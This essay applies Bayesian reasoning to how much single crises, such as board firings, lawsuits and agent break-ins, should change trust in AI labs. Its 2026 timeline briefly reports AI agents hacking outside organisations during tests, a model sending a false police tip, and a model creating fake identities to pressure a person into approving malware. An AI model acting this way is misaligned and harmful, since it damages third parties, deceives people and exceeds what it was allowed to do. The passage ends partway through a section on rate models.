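# How much a single dramatic event should change beliefs about AI governance and the trustworthiness of AI labs

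## What a dramatic event is, and what it means to update on it

Companies that build advanced AI have had a series of public crises since late 2023. OpenAI's board fired the company's chief executive, who returned within days. AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) broke into other companies' systems during tests. Some researchers resigned publicly, and others lost their jobs over alleged leaks. After each episode, some commentators say it changes everything, while others say it changes nothing. Readers deciding how far to trust an AI company, or the arrangements for governing AI, have to judge which view is closer to the truth.

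Both reactions can appear in one article. In *AI's four colliding crises*, Pandey (2026) listed safety scares, political defeats, falling share prices and executive scandals under the headline "AI's trust collapse", then acknowledged that the industry's troubles were "partly growing pains". The evidence for the collapse included the ouster of Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, but Nvidia had reinstated him by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AISN #86*.

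A dramatic event is a sudden, widely reported episode, such as a firing, a breach or a leak, that people treat as revealing something general. People often disagree about what it reveals. According to the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026), industry critics blame many of the recent hacks by AI agents on security lapses at the companies, while others worry that such agents could break away and pursue an agenda of their own. The first view is about the companies and the second is about the technology, so a single break-in might be strong evidence for one and weak evidence for the other.

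### Several questions under the name of trust

An AI lab is a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Company governance means the boards, policies and internal checks that decide what a lab does. Public governance means the laws, regulators and agreements that constrain labs from outside. The two can overlap, as in the safety accord that President Trump announced with the heads of leading AI companies in September 2026. The accord is an agreement with outsiders, but it is voluntary, so it works only as well as each company's internal checks do. Six weeks later, Pandey notes, Democrats about to take control of Congress were planning many AI bills. A boardroom quarrel at one lab is evidence about company governance at that lab. Anyone who uses it as evidence about public governance has to show a link, for instance that a law or an accord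 relied on that board.

Trustworthiness, likewise, means how far people can rely on a lab in a stated respect, such as keeping its commitments or reporting its failures. Without a stated respect, "can we trust this lab?" is several questions. The lawsuit that California brought against OpenAI in November 2026 raises at least four. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state accuses the company of poor security practices, misleading the public about how unsafe its products are, stonewalling the state's investigation, and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. These are allegations, and OpenAI replies that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general. Believing one of them would not in itself be a reason to believe the rest. For example, the state claims that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during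 testing. That number is relevant to security, and separately to candour, because OpenAI had publicly disclosed a lower one.

An incident that does little damage can still raise questions about a lab's candour. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics, the government said that no personal information had been accessed. According to the Associated Press, the prime minister complained that OpenAI took too long to disclose the incident.

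The firing of three OpenAI safety researchers in October 2026 is harder to classify. The researchers accused the company of putting corporate interests before safety, and OpenAI said it had dismissed them for a "breach of trust", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) includes a longer statement in which OpenAI denies that the decision had anything to do with raising safety concerns. It also reports the researchers' fear that the company's communications about the firings had chilled open disagreement inside it. Both sides could be right, because a company can fire people for mishandling information and still frighten their colleagues into silence. So "OpenAI punishes dissent" and "OpenAI's staff now feel less free to dissent" need separate probabilities.

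### Bayes' rule in odds form

To update on an event is to change the probability one gives a claim after learning of the event. The arithmetic is easiest in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a claim with a probability of 20% has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. Going the other way, odds of *q* correspond to a probability of *q*/(1 + *q*). Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Bayesian Updating*, a set of notes for a university course in probability, derive the rule for changing them:

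posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability someone gives a claim before learning of the event, and the posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the event if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. The event supports the claim if the ratio is above 1 and counts against it if the ratio is below 1. If the ratio is exactly 1, the event is not evidence either way, however shocking it is.

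*Introduction to Bayes' rule* (Yudkowsky, 2016) gives a medical example. A patient comes from a population with one sick person for every four healthy ones, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4. A test comes back positive for 90% of sick people and 30% of healthy people, so the likelihood ratio for a positive result is 90/30, or 3. If the patient tests positive, the posterior odds are 3 to 4, and the probability of sickness rises from 20% to about 43%.

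It is easy to look only at the 90%. Someone who says "a reckless lab would have had exactly this kind of breach" makes the same mistake, because the breach is evidence of recklessness only if a careful lab would have been less likely to have one. Orloff and Bloom give an example in which including the neglected probability reverses the conclusion. Two people leave blood at the scene of a crime. One trace is type O, which 60% of the local population has, and the other is type AB, which 1% has. A suspect named Oliver has type O, yet the blood is weak evidence that he was not there. If he was there, the other person must have had type AB, which has a probability of 0.01. If two strangers were there instead, the probability of finding one O and one AB is 2 × 0.6 × 0.01, or 0.012. The ratio of the first probability to the second is 0.83. For a suspect with type AB, the same traces give a ratio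 of 50.

The numbers in the rule usually come from base rates. A base rate is how often something happens in a set of comparable cases, called the reference class. Both the prior and the likelihood ratio can depend on base rates, as a second medical example from Orloff and Bloom shows. A disease affects 0.5% of a population, and that base rate sets the prior. A screening test catches 99% of people who have the disease but also flags 2% of those who don't, and that 2% is a base rate used in the likelihood ratio, which comes to about 50. A positive result is therefore strong evidence of disease, but the disease is so rare that the posterior odds of having it are only about 1 to 4.

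The reference class is fairly obvious for patients, but people disagree about it for AI labs, though they seldom use the term. OpenAI's spokesperson told NPR that California was singling the company out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". This compares OpenAI with other labs, and some of them have had similar failures: Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed in 2026 that their models had hacked outside organisations during tests. If careful labs have such failures about as often as careless ones, a failure is only weak evidence of which kind OpenAI is. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, instead drew the comparison with cars and toys, whose makers must not test them on the public without safeguards. OpenAI's record looks much worse by that comparison. Both choices are defensible. Other labs are the better class for judging whether OpenAI is worse than its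 rivals, but not for judging whether the whole industry is careless, because the industry would then be setting its own standard.

### The event that does not happen

Bayes' rule has a consequence that is easy to state and hard to live by. If an event would raise the probability of a claim, then the absence of that event must lower it. Yudkowsky's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007) gives the principle its name and a short derivation. Write H for the claim and E for the event. Then

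P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The left side is the prior, and the right side is the average of the two possible posteriors, each weighted by its probability. So before finding out, a forecaster should expect an average change of zero.

Before the patient's test result arrives, the chance of a positive is 42% (18 percentage points from sick people and 24 from healthy ones). A positive would raise the probability of sickness from 20% to about 43%, and a negative would lower it to about 3.4%. The rise weighted by 42% and the fall weighted by 58% cancel, so the expected probability after the test is still 20%.

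The update after a breach and the update after a quiet month need not be the same size. In an invented example, someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain lab is careless, and that a careless lab has a 10% chance of a serious breach in any month, compared with 2% for a careful lab. A breach would raise the 20% to about 56%, while a month without one would lower it to about 18.7%. Because a breach has only a 3.6% chance of happening in a given month, the large but unlikely rise balances the small but likely fall. A sharp reaction to a breach can therefore be consistent, but only if the person's confidence in the lab had been rising slightly through the quiet months. Someone who reacts sharply without having made those small updates is counting only the bad news.

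Yudkowsky takes his example of inconsistent observers from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described how their accusers reasoned. The accusers treated a woman's fear in prison as proof of guilt, and did the same if she was unafraid. Observers of AI companies can make the same mistake by treating a lab's disclosure of an incident as proof of recklessness and its silence as proof of a cover-up. A disclosure can lower the probability that a lab's security is good and raise the probability that the lab reports its failures, since those are separate claims. But under the rules of probability, disclosure and silence cannot both count against the lab on the same claim.

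By the same principle, someone who is sure that another scandal is coming and that it will lower their trust in a lab should already trust the lab less.

### The main episodes, November 2023 to December 2026

Each date is the day the public learned of the episode, sometimes months after it happened. Dates from July to October 2026 come from the Associated Press unless an entry names another source.

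- 17 November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman, the chief executive, who returns within days.
- April 2024: OpenAI fires the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak, an allegation he disputes, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.
- February 2026: Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly quit, as Barrett (2026) reports in *AI safety shake-up*.
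- 21 July 2026: OpenAI announces that its AI system hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI software.
- 30 July 2026: Anthropic says that its models hacked three organisations during tests.
- 5 August 2026: Meta discloses that one of its models hacked another company during a test.
- 18 September 2026: Google confirms that its Gemini model hacked three companies in May.
- 24 September 2026: Australia's prime minister says that an OpenAI agent infiltrated a government health-statistics portal in June.
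- 25 September 2026: OpenAI says that its agents interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways.
- 26 September 2026: OpenAI announces a pause in training its most advanced models, according to Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*.
- Late September 2026: David Robinson of OpenAI's Safety Systems team resigns and criticises the company in The Atlantic, according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026).
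- 28 September 2026: OpenAI delays the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns that its researchers voiced.
- 28 September 2026: The research lab Transluce reports failed attempts by AI agents, in May and June, to hack a Canadian government website.
- 29 September 2026: President Trump announces the voluntary safety accord, as Pandey notes.
- 1 October 2026: OpenAI confirms that it has fired three safety researchers, according to Geo News.
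- 9 October 2026: Anthropic discloses that one of its models sent a false tip about a homicide to a Philadelphia police website in July.
- 23 October 2026: Anthropic discloses that its model Mythos 5 created fake identities to press a person into approving malware.
- 12 November 2026: Four advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, as the Center for AI Safety reports.
- 16 November 2026: California sues OpenAI, as NPR reports.
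- 18 November 2026: Critics of Anthropic publish a statement on its risk-taking, the day before its stock-market debut, according to the Center for AI Safety, which led the statement.
- 30 November 2026: Anthropic says that it will delay training its next model by at least six weeks, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.
- Early December 2026: The US government and eight technology companies, Anthropic and OpenAI among them, urge a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, as thezvi reports in *AI #197*.

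### The two poles

At one extreme, some people think a careful forecaster should already have expected episodes like these at some rate, so any single one should barely change a belief about a lab or about AI governance. At the other, people think a crisis can show how a lab behaves when its interests conflict with its promises, which years of ordinary business would never reveal, and that a forecaster who barely updates is ignoring the best evidence available.

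## The argument for updating little on single events, and its limits

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argued for small updates in a January 2024 essay called "Against Learning From Dramatic Events". He advises estimating in advance how often a given kind of bad event will happen and deciding how much effort to put into preventing it. When one happens, he thinks the estimate should change only a little.

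His opening example is the dispute over whether COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory. He argues that few people still think such leaks are impossible, so a reasonable person should already have given some probability to one starting a pandemic. He supposes the chance is about 20% per decade. On his figures, proof that COVID was a lab leak would raise this to 27.5%, and proof that it wasn't would leave it at 19% or 20%. Anyone who would ban dangerous virology at 27.5% should probably ban it at 20% too, so settling the dispute should hardly affect policy.

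Alexander treats terrorism the same way. Before September 2001, an analyst could have counted small attacks every few years and large ones every decade or so, and extrapolated to an enormous one perhaps every fifty years. A government could then have asked whether it would wish, on the day of the enormous attack, that it had spent more on prevention. If so, it should have spent the money beforehand. After the attack, officials would check that their estimated frequency still looked right and carry on. Alexander thinks the United States instead went from neglecting terrorism to seeing terrorists everywhere, and he counts the invasion of Iraq among the results. He doesn't think his method justifies complacency, and he wants people to worry more about nuclear terrorism, which others dismiss as science fiction because it has never happened.

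One more instance of a common kind of event should hardly change our beliefs. If 10% of people have sexually harassed someone, a community of 10,000 contains about 1,000 harassers, and a news report about one of them is no reason to think the community is worse than others. Likewise, a company with thousands of employees will lose some over disagreements every year, so one angry resignation is weak evidence that it treats dissent worse than its rivals do.

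### Opposite lessons from FTX and OpenAI

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022 in a fraud scandal. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major donor to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Alexander belongs to the movement, and he calls the FTX collapse and the OpenAI board crisis a year later its two biggest disasters. People drew opposite lessons from them:

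| After FTX | After the OpenAI board crisis |
|---|---|
| Call out a deceptive chief executive early, even without proof | Don't accuse a chief executive of deception without proof |
| Companies need strong boards | Strong boards are dangerous and should act cautiously |
| In a scandal, say nothing until a good lawyer approves | Give your side immediately, or everyone will turn against you |
| Do what is plainly right instead of calculating | Play corporate politics, or lose at once |

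Someone who takes the lessons of FTX to heart will repeat the OpenAI board's mistakes, and if they then react just as strongly to the board's failure, they will be vulnerable to another FTX. Alexander recommends looking at many cases, because people can learn how much evidence to demand before accusing a powerful person only by seeing a range of outcomes.

The example is more persuasive about rules of conduct than about beliefs. Advice such as "call out deception early" can conflict with other advice even when the beliefs behind them are compatible. A careful forecaster can conclude from FTX that an admired founder is more likely to be hiding something, and from the board crisis that a board is more likely to lose if it won't explain itself. Some commenters on Alexander's essay also found lessons that the two episodes share. One suggested that effective altruists are poor at dealing with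 institutions, and another thought that a weak board is better than none but will lose to whoever controls the money.

### Caplan's stronger view

The economist Bryan Caplan goes further than Alexander. In *Against Recent Events*, he calls the phrase "Recent events show X" perhaps the clearest sign of a demagogue. He thinks almost nothing in the news is informative enough to support a general conclusion, though he allows a few exceptions each century, such as the fall of the Berlin Wall. In his view, serious thinkers rely on the whole of human history, while demagogues wait until events go their way and then say the events prove what they always believed.

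Caplan applies the rule to himself. He promises never to claim that recent events have vindicated him, and he says the outcome of a bet doesn't show much either. He finds it more revealing that people rarely agree to bet on their claims, which he takes as a sign that they don't quite believe them.

Caplan's warning about people who wait for convenient news is sound, but his conclusion is too strong. History consists of events that were once recent, so if none of them carried any information, history wouldn't either. Each of twenty independent events with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 should change beliefs only slightly, but their combined ratio is about 38. Caplan's view also suits old questions better than new ones. There are centuries of evidence on whether democracies go to war with each other, but only a few years on how companies behave when their AI agents break into other people's computers.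 Widening the reference class to include, for example, chemical and nuclear companies requires arguing that AI labs resemble them.

### How the hypotheses set the size of the update

Alexander bases his lab-leak figures on two hypotheses that he considers equally likely, one putting the chance of a lab-leak pandemic at 33% per decade and the other at 10%. His starting forecast is their average, 21.5%. A pandemic is 3.3 times as probable on the 33% hypothesis, so one lab-leak pandemic raises the probability of that hypothesis from 50% to about 77%. The forecast for the next decade is then 0.77 × 33% + 0.23 × 10%, or about 27.7%, though Alexander rounds slightly differently. If a decade passes without a lab-leak pandemic, the forecast instead falls from 21.5% to about 19.8%.

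Now replace the two hypotheses with 42% and 1%, again at even odds. The starting forecast is still 21.5%, but the results are very different:

| Hypotheses (chance per decade) | Starting forecast | After one event | After a quiet decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% or 10% | 21.5% | 27.7% | 19.8% |
| 42% or 1% | 21.5% | 41.0% | 16.1% |

A single event nearly doubles the second forecast because it almost rules out the 1% hypothesis. So the update in Alexander's example is small because of the hypotheses he chose, not because there was only one event.

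A short formula gives the size of the change. Call the starting forecast *m*. When the event happens, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on each hypothesis by the rate which that hypothesis predicts, and divides it by *m*. Averaging the rates with these new weights gives

forecast after one event = *m* + *v*/*m*

where *v* is the variance of the rates, a measure of how far apart the hypotheses are. In Alexander's example, *v* is 0.115², or about 0.013, and dividing by 0.215 gives a rise of about 6 percentage points. With 42% and 1%, *v* is 0.205², or about 0.042, and the rise is about 20 points. Models that allow a whole range of possible rates obey the same formula. If *v* is zero, the forecaster is certain of the rate and no event will ever change the forecast.

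Close hypotheses have a further drawback. Someone who considers only a 33% and a 10% chance per decade could live through ten lab-leak pandemics in ten decades and still never forecast more than 33%. One commenter on the essay gave an example with hypotheses at opposite extremes, in which someone gives an 80% chance to lab-leak pandemics being impossible and a 20% chance to their happening every decade. A single lab-leak pandemic would then raise that person's forecast from 20% to 100%.

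The policy conclusion also depends on which hypotheses are chosen. With Alexander's, the forecast is about 28% or about 20%, and few people would ban research in one case and allow it in the other. With the wider pair, the forecast is 41% or 16%, and many people might change their position on a ban. Even the smaller change matters, because a rise from 21.5% to 27.7% increases the expected number of such pandemics by more than a quarter.

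For AI labs, the size of an update depends on how much a forecaster thinks labs could differ. Someone who believes that all the leading labs have similar security should update little after a break-in at one of them. Someone who thinks that some have excellent security and others almost none, and can't yet tell which is which, should update a lot.

These figures apply only if the event certainly happened as described. Alexander notes that someone who thought lab leaks very unlikely should also be slow to accept that COVID was one, although he warns that this reasoning easily goes wrong. When the facts are in dispute, the forecast should be an average of the two possible results, weighted by their probabilities. If the evidence made it 60% probable that COVID was a lab leak, the forecast in his example would be 0.6 × 27.7% + 0.4 × 19.8%, or about 24.5%. The same method applies to an accusation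 that a lab denies.

### The exceptions Alexander grants

Alexander doesn't claim that people should ignore dramatic events. He gives several reasons to respond to them or to learn from them:

- People may need help. A city that a hurricane has flooded needs aid even if everyone had judged the risk of hurricanes correctly.
- An event can remind people to bring an old forecast up to date with everything that has happened since they made it.
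- An investigation can uncover something that the forecast left out, such as an organisation that has just taken up terrorism and means to continue.
- Some events seemed so improbable that even one calls for a large update. Anyone who learned that King Charles was secretly an alien lizard should start to wonder about Joe Biden.
- Some questions are about how a particular person or thing works. A spouse who is unfaithful at the first opportunity will probably be unfaithful again.

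He gives the most weight to another reason, that a dramatic event can rally people who already wanted change. But he thinks this affects what they can achieve more than what they should believe.

The lizard and the unfaithful spouse are better seen as further uses of the formula than as exceptions to it. A faithful spouse and an unfaithful one behave very differently when an opportunity comes, so one observation can nearly settle which kind a spouse is. Much of the argument about trusting AI labs is about whether an incident is more like a hurricane or an affair. A break-in by an agent during a test is partly an accident, and some rate of accidents is to be expected. But managers who chose to conceal the break-in would be likely to make such a choice again. If California is right that OpenAI under-reported its losses of control, and managers did so knowingly, that would be evidence about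 their character, and Alexander's argument for a small update would not apply.

An event is not an exception merely because forecasters gave it a low probability. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 39 people estimated the chance that FTX would fail to hand over customers' assets on request by the end of 2022 (*What is a counterparty risk of FTX*, 2021). Their combined forecast was 2%, with a range of 1% to 5%, and FTX did fail to hand over the assets. That alone doesn't prove the forecast wrong, because things with a 2% chance happen one time in fifty.

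How far a forecaster should then have moved depends on which default rates they had thought possible. In an invented example, someone assigns 95% probability to well-regarded exchanges defaulting 1% of the time over such a period, and 5% to their defaulting 20% of the time. Their forecast of a default is just under 2%. After one default, the probability of the 20% rate rises to about 51%, and the forecast for the next well-regarded exchange rises to nearly 11%. Someone who had been certain of a 2% rate would still forecast 2%.

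Several commenters on Alexander's essay thought that he relied too much on rates staying the same. Terrorists copy successful attacks, and governments act to prevent more. He takes the steady rate of attacks after 2001 as a sign that the reaction was excessive, but commenters pointed out that the reaction may have prevented a rise. A similar problem will arise with AI. OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models in September 2026 after a run of incidents. If few incidents follow, we won't be able to tell from the count whether the danger was always small or the pause worked.

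### People who had no forecast beforehand

Alexander's advice suits people who had thought about the subject before the event, and most people hadn't. Commenters objected that someone who had never heard of risky virology, or who vaguely assumed that scientists were careful, would be right to change their mind sharply on learning of a lab leak. It isn't stupid to have no forecast, either. One commenter had been reading about declining bee populations for about twenty years without making the problem a priority. Nobody has time to study every danger that someone warns about, so it can be sensible to wait for a disaster before paying attention.

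People who do study risks for a living can have the same problem. In *How could we have avoided this*, an online discussion among effective altruists after FTX collapsed, one participant argued that their main mistake was failing to treat misconduct at FTX as a topic worth discussing, rather than misjudging its probability, which few people had estimated at all. Another participant replied that the topic was easy to pick with hindsight. Beforehand, they would have had to take competent people away from other work to investigate many possible failures, each with perhaps a 1% chance.

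This makes Alexander's method seriously difficult to follow, but it doesn't justify an unlimited update. A newcomer who learns of one disaster should find out how often such disasters happen, and the answer may be reassuring or alarming. Someone who first thought about the security of AI labs when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 would do better to look up other incidents than to treat that one as typical. A dramatic event is a good occasion for this because, as one commenter noted, it usually produces far more evidence than an ordinary one, from many sources that people can check against each other.

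The newcomer still has to choose a reference class, and that choice affects how surprising an event seems. In the FTX discussion, one participant guessed that perhaps 30% of cryptocurrency exchanges fail and 5% commit fraud, while another put the risk of fraud at 10% or more. Neither cited data, but anyone who had thought of FTX as a cryptocurrency exchange would have been less surprised by its failure than someone who thought of it as a company that leading investors had vetted.

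### Credit for critics who predicted the failure

An event can also change how much weight other people's opinions deserve. *Wrong lessons from the FTX catastrophe*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, drew a long argument about whether the movement's critics now deserved to be believed more. One commenter reasoned from Bayes' rule that if the collapse was evidence for something the critics had long claimed, everyone should move towards the critics' view, even if the critics disliked the movement or argued in bad faith. The commenter suggested stopping short of full agreement, somewhere around the position of a good-faith critic.

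The same commenter acknowledged that some critics make vague claims and later describe them as exact predictions. Another participant, who had followed cryptocurrency news closely, added that every exchange has sceptics, and those who turn out to be right come back to say so. He remembered fewer warning signs about FTX than about some other cryptocurrency ventures, and warned that the case might show only that one dishonest man fooled people. Someone else found it absurd to call the collapse unforeseeable, since FTX was an unregulated offshore exchange with an affiliated hedge fund.

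The likelihood ratio can account for both concerns. Suppose a critic with real insight into AI labs had a 90% chance of predicting "a scandal at a leading lab", and a critic who attacks everything had an 80% chance. A correct prediction then gives a ratio of only about 1.1 in favour of insight. Now suppose the prediction was that an agent would escape from a security test and attack an outside company. If the insightful critic had a 10% chance of predicting this and the indiscriminate one a 0.5% chance, the ratio is 20. These numbers are invented, but they show why it helps to check exactly what a critic wrote before the event. A correct warning about weak security at OpenAI is also not evidence for the critic's claims about its motives.

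An event that barely changes the forecast for an industry can still change whose forecasts to trust. Some commenters on Alexander's essay made a similar point about COVID. They cared less about how often laboratories leak than about how confidently officials and journalists had dismissed the possibility of a leak. One of them noticed that Alexander's argument applies here too, because the media had been confidently wrong before and another case was not much of a surprise.

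### When rare events do most of the harm

Alexander's method also relies on past events being a usable guide to future ones. That is doubtful where harm is fat-tailed, meaning that a few extreme events account for most of the damage. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former derivatives trader who writes about extreme risks, and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, have debated how much forecasters can contribute in such cases.

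Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, distinguish the chance that harm will exceed some threshold from the expected harm beyond it. If K is the threshold and P(x) is the probability that harm exceeds x, the expected harm from events above the threshold is

K × P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, with the integral running from K to infinity

The first term is the harm at the threshold multiplied by the chance of exceeding it. The integral adds the expected harm beyond the threshold, and it can be much larger than the first term. Under a power law, P(x) equals (L/x)^α, where L sets the scale and α is the tail index, which is lower when the tail is fatter. The integral then equals K × P(K)/(α − 1). With a tail index of 3, it is half the size of the first term, and with a tail index of 1.1, it is ten times the size. At 1 or below, it is infinite unless something, such as the size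 of the world's population, limits the harm. Taleb and colleagues put the tail index for both pandemics and wars well below 1.

A small error in a probability can therefore mean a large error in the estimated harm. With a tail index of 0.5, for example, 1% of events cause harm above 10,000 × L, and 0.5% cause harm above 40,000 × L. An error of half a percentage point in the probability here changes the estimated size of the disaster by a factor of four.

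This weakens the argument for small updates in one respect. A long run of minor incidents is a poor guide to the worst case, and a single extreme event can be a better one. A commenter on Alexander's essay who works with earthquake data explained that California has records of about a million earthquakes, nearly all tiny. A new large one is evidence about how large earthquakes there can get. But fat tails don't justify reading a general lesson into every dramatic event. When opponents asked to see the results of Taleb's investment strategy, he and his colleagues replied that a single track record can't support a general claim.

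Tetlock, Lu and Mellers had made the request in *False Dichotomy Alert*, which defends forecasting tournaments, in which people compete to give accurate probabilities for political and economic events. Tetlock's team won a series of tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Across more than 400 questions, its errors on a standard measure were 25% to 70% lower than those of the comparison groups. But the organisers had chosen questions that would resolve soon, about outcomes that experts thought were between 10% and 90% likely. Tetlock and colleagues concede that no one has tested whether their methods work for very rare disasters, and that there are good statistical reasons to expect the benefit to shrink towards zero as events become rarer.

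They counter that precaution needs probabilities too. A society that refuses to estimate the chance of a catastrophe cannot separate serious warnings from fanciful ones, and would have to let anyone with a frightening enough story block genetically modified crops or a particle collider. Better forecasters can catch the same number of real threats with fewer false alarms. In an illustration based on their earlier research, ordinary forecasters who catch half of the real threats raise false alarms in 31% of the cases where there is no threat, while the best forecasters catch the same share with false alarms in 16%. How many false alarms to accept is a value judgement, which they leave to policymakers.

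The two sides disagree less about AI incidents than their tone suggests. Agents broke into outside systems several times in 2026, so forecasters can begin to estimate how often that happens, and each new case should move the estimate less than the one before. But they can't learn from those cases how much damage the worst break-in could do. For a danger of that kind, the size of an update is also a poor guide to how large the response should be. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent American president would have done in autumn 2019 if intelligence briefings had raised the chance of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. A pandemic would still have been unlikely, but the increase could have justified a great deal of preparation.

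## Stating the claim and calculating the size of the update

The same event can almost settle one claim and barely affect another, so people should decide exactly which claim they are evaluating before estimating how strongly the event bears on it.

### Writing a claim that could turn out false

The belief that "this lab can't be trusted" is hard to update because nobody can say what would show it to be wrong. A usable claim makes clear whom it is about, what period it covers, what would count for or against it, and how anyone would find out. "During 2027, at least one of this lab's agents will break into an outside system, and the lab or the victim will confirm it" will be true or false by the end of that year. "This lab's leaders give regulators false accounts when the truth would embarrass them" is harder to check, but investigators with access to internal messages could compare what the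 leaders knew with what they said.

The claim also has to go beyond the event. After a break-in, a forecaster wants to know whether it will happen again, or whether managers had ignored a warning. Raising the probability of "this lab's agents broke into another company" to 100% answers neither question. People who word the claim after the event can also include details from it without noticing. For example, "boards that meet by video call make rash decisions" might fit one notorious episode perfectly but have no other evidence to support it.

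A good check is to name something that could happen in the next year and would make the claim less probable. If nothing could, the event can't have made the claim more probable either, by the conservation of expected evidence.

### Rates, dispositions and mechanisms

Most claims about labs are of one of these kinds:

- A **rate** is how often something happens, such as the number of breaches at a lab each year.
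- A **disposition** is how particular people tend to behave when the occasion arises, such as whether a lab's leaders mislead regulators.
- A **mechanism** is an arrangement that may or may not work when someone uses it, such as a board's power to overrule the chief executive.

Every year adds to what we know about how often an event happens, even if it doesn't happen that year. Once the record is long, one more event changes the estimated rate only slightly. For example, a lab that has logged 100 minor security incidents in ten years has averaged ten a year, and the next incident hardly changes that average.

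Evidence about people's dispositions comes from occasions that tempt them to behave badly. Suppose that, when the truth is awkward, dishonest leaders would give a false account 40% of the time and honest leaders 2% of the time, since honest people are sometimes wrong about the facts. One false account then has a likelihood ratio of 20 in favor of dishonesty. A truthful account has a ratio of 0.6/0.98, or about 0.61, so it takes about six truthful accounts to cancel out a false one. However, this evidence is about particular leaders, so it should count for less once they have left.

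A mechanism can go untested for years. A company's rules may allow the board to dismiss the chief executive, but until a board tries, one that could enforce a dismissal looks much like one that couldn't. Ten years without an attempt therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1, and the first attempt may be more informative than all of them together. Physical defences can also go untested. *The risk of a major nuclear accident* (Lévêque, 2013) reports that the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan was designed for a magnitude 7.9 earthquake and a wave of 3.1 metres. In March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake struck, followed by a wave more than 10 metres high. Decades without such a wave could not have shown whether the plant would survive one.

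The lessons of a single test apply mainly to similar conditions. A board that loses to a popular chief executive might still win against an unpopular one. If the owners later repair the mechanism, for example by appointing stronger directors or building a higher sea wall, the update applies to the old arrangement.

A single break-in by a lab's AI agent can bear on every kind of claim. It adds to the count of such incidents and shows that the lab's containment failed at least once. What the managers then tell the victim is evidence about the managers' honesty.

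### One event and two claims

Suppose a lab's board fires the chief executive, who returns within days. The lab and the numbers below are invented. A forecaster wants to update the probabilities of two claims, each of which starts at 50%. The first, "the board cannot make a dismissal last", is about a mechanism, and the second, "the lab hides safety problems", is about a disposition.

In experiments that Lévêque describes, by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues, people made far fewer mistakes with Bayes' rule when they saw counts of cases instead of percentages. The forecaster can therefore picture 200 labs whose boards have just dismissed their chief executives. In 100 of them the board cannot make a dismissal stick, and in the other 100 it can. The forecaster estimates that the chief executive would be back within days at 70 labs in the first group and 10 in the second.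 Of the 80 labs where that happens, 70 have boards that cannot make a dismissal stick, so the probability of the claim rises from 50% to 70/80, or 87.5%. In the odds form of Bayes' rule, the likelihood ratio is 0.7/0.1, or 7, so even odds become 7 to 1.

The first estimate is below 100 because some chief executives would take longer to return or would prefer another job. The second is above zero because a board with the power to enforce its decision might discover that the decision was a mistake and reverse it.

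For the claim about hiding safety problems, the forecaster imagines 100 labs that hide them and 100 that don't, and estimates that 15 of the first group and 10 of the second would go through the whole episode, from the dismissal to the return, over several years. Hidden problems give directors an extra reason to fire someone, but boards also fire people over money, strategy and personal quarrels. The ratio of 15 to 10 is 1.5. Of the 25 labs with such an episode, 15 hide safety problems, so the probability rises only from 50% to 60%.

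The table shows what happens when the inputs change:

| Claim | Probability of the event if the claim is true | Probability if it is false | Ratio | From 50% to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board cannot make a dismissal stick | 0.70 | 0.10 | 7 | 87.5% |
| | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5 | 83.3% |
| | 0.70 | 0.20 | 3.5 | 77.8% |
| | 0.70 | 0.05 | 14 | 93.3% |
| Lab hides safety problems | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.5 | 60% |
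| | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 | 75% |
| | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1 | 50% |
| | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.67 | 40% |

The conclusion about the board holds up well, because every row supports it and the lowest result is still nearly 78%. The conclusion about hiding safety problems is fragile. Changing one input by five percentage points can remove the evidence, and swapping the two inputs reverses the conclusion. One could defend the reversed version by arguing that a lab that hides its problems well gives its directors less reason to object.

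Errors in the smaller probability matter most. Cutting 0.10 to 0.05 doubles the ratio, while raising 0.70 to 0.75 increases it by only about 7%. Forecasters should therefore spend most of their effort estimating the probability of the event if the claim is false, which people tend to neglect.

The result also depends on the starting probability. If each claim had started at 10%, the same ratios would have raised the first to about 44% and the second to about 14%. So a forecaster who thought the board was probably strong should end up unsure, while one who thought the lab was probably candid should still think so.

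The calculation for the board also omits the probability that a board would attempt a dismissal at all. A board that suspects it is powerless is less likely to try. If such boards are half as likely to attempt a dismissal, the attempt itself has a ratio of 0.5, which reduces the combined ratio from 7 to 3.5 and the result to 77.8%.

### Calculating a change in a rate

The board either can or can't enforce a dismissal, but a breach rate can be any number from zero up. Forecasters often estimate such rates with the gamma–Poisson model, which combines an assumption about how events occur with a distribution describing the forecaster's uncertainty about the rate.

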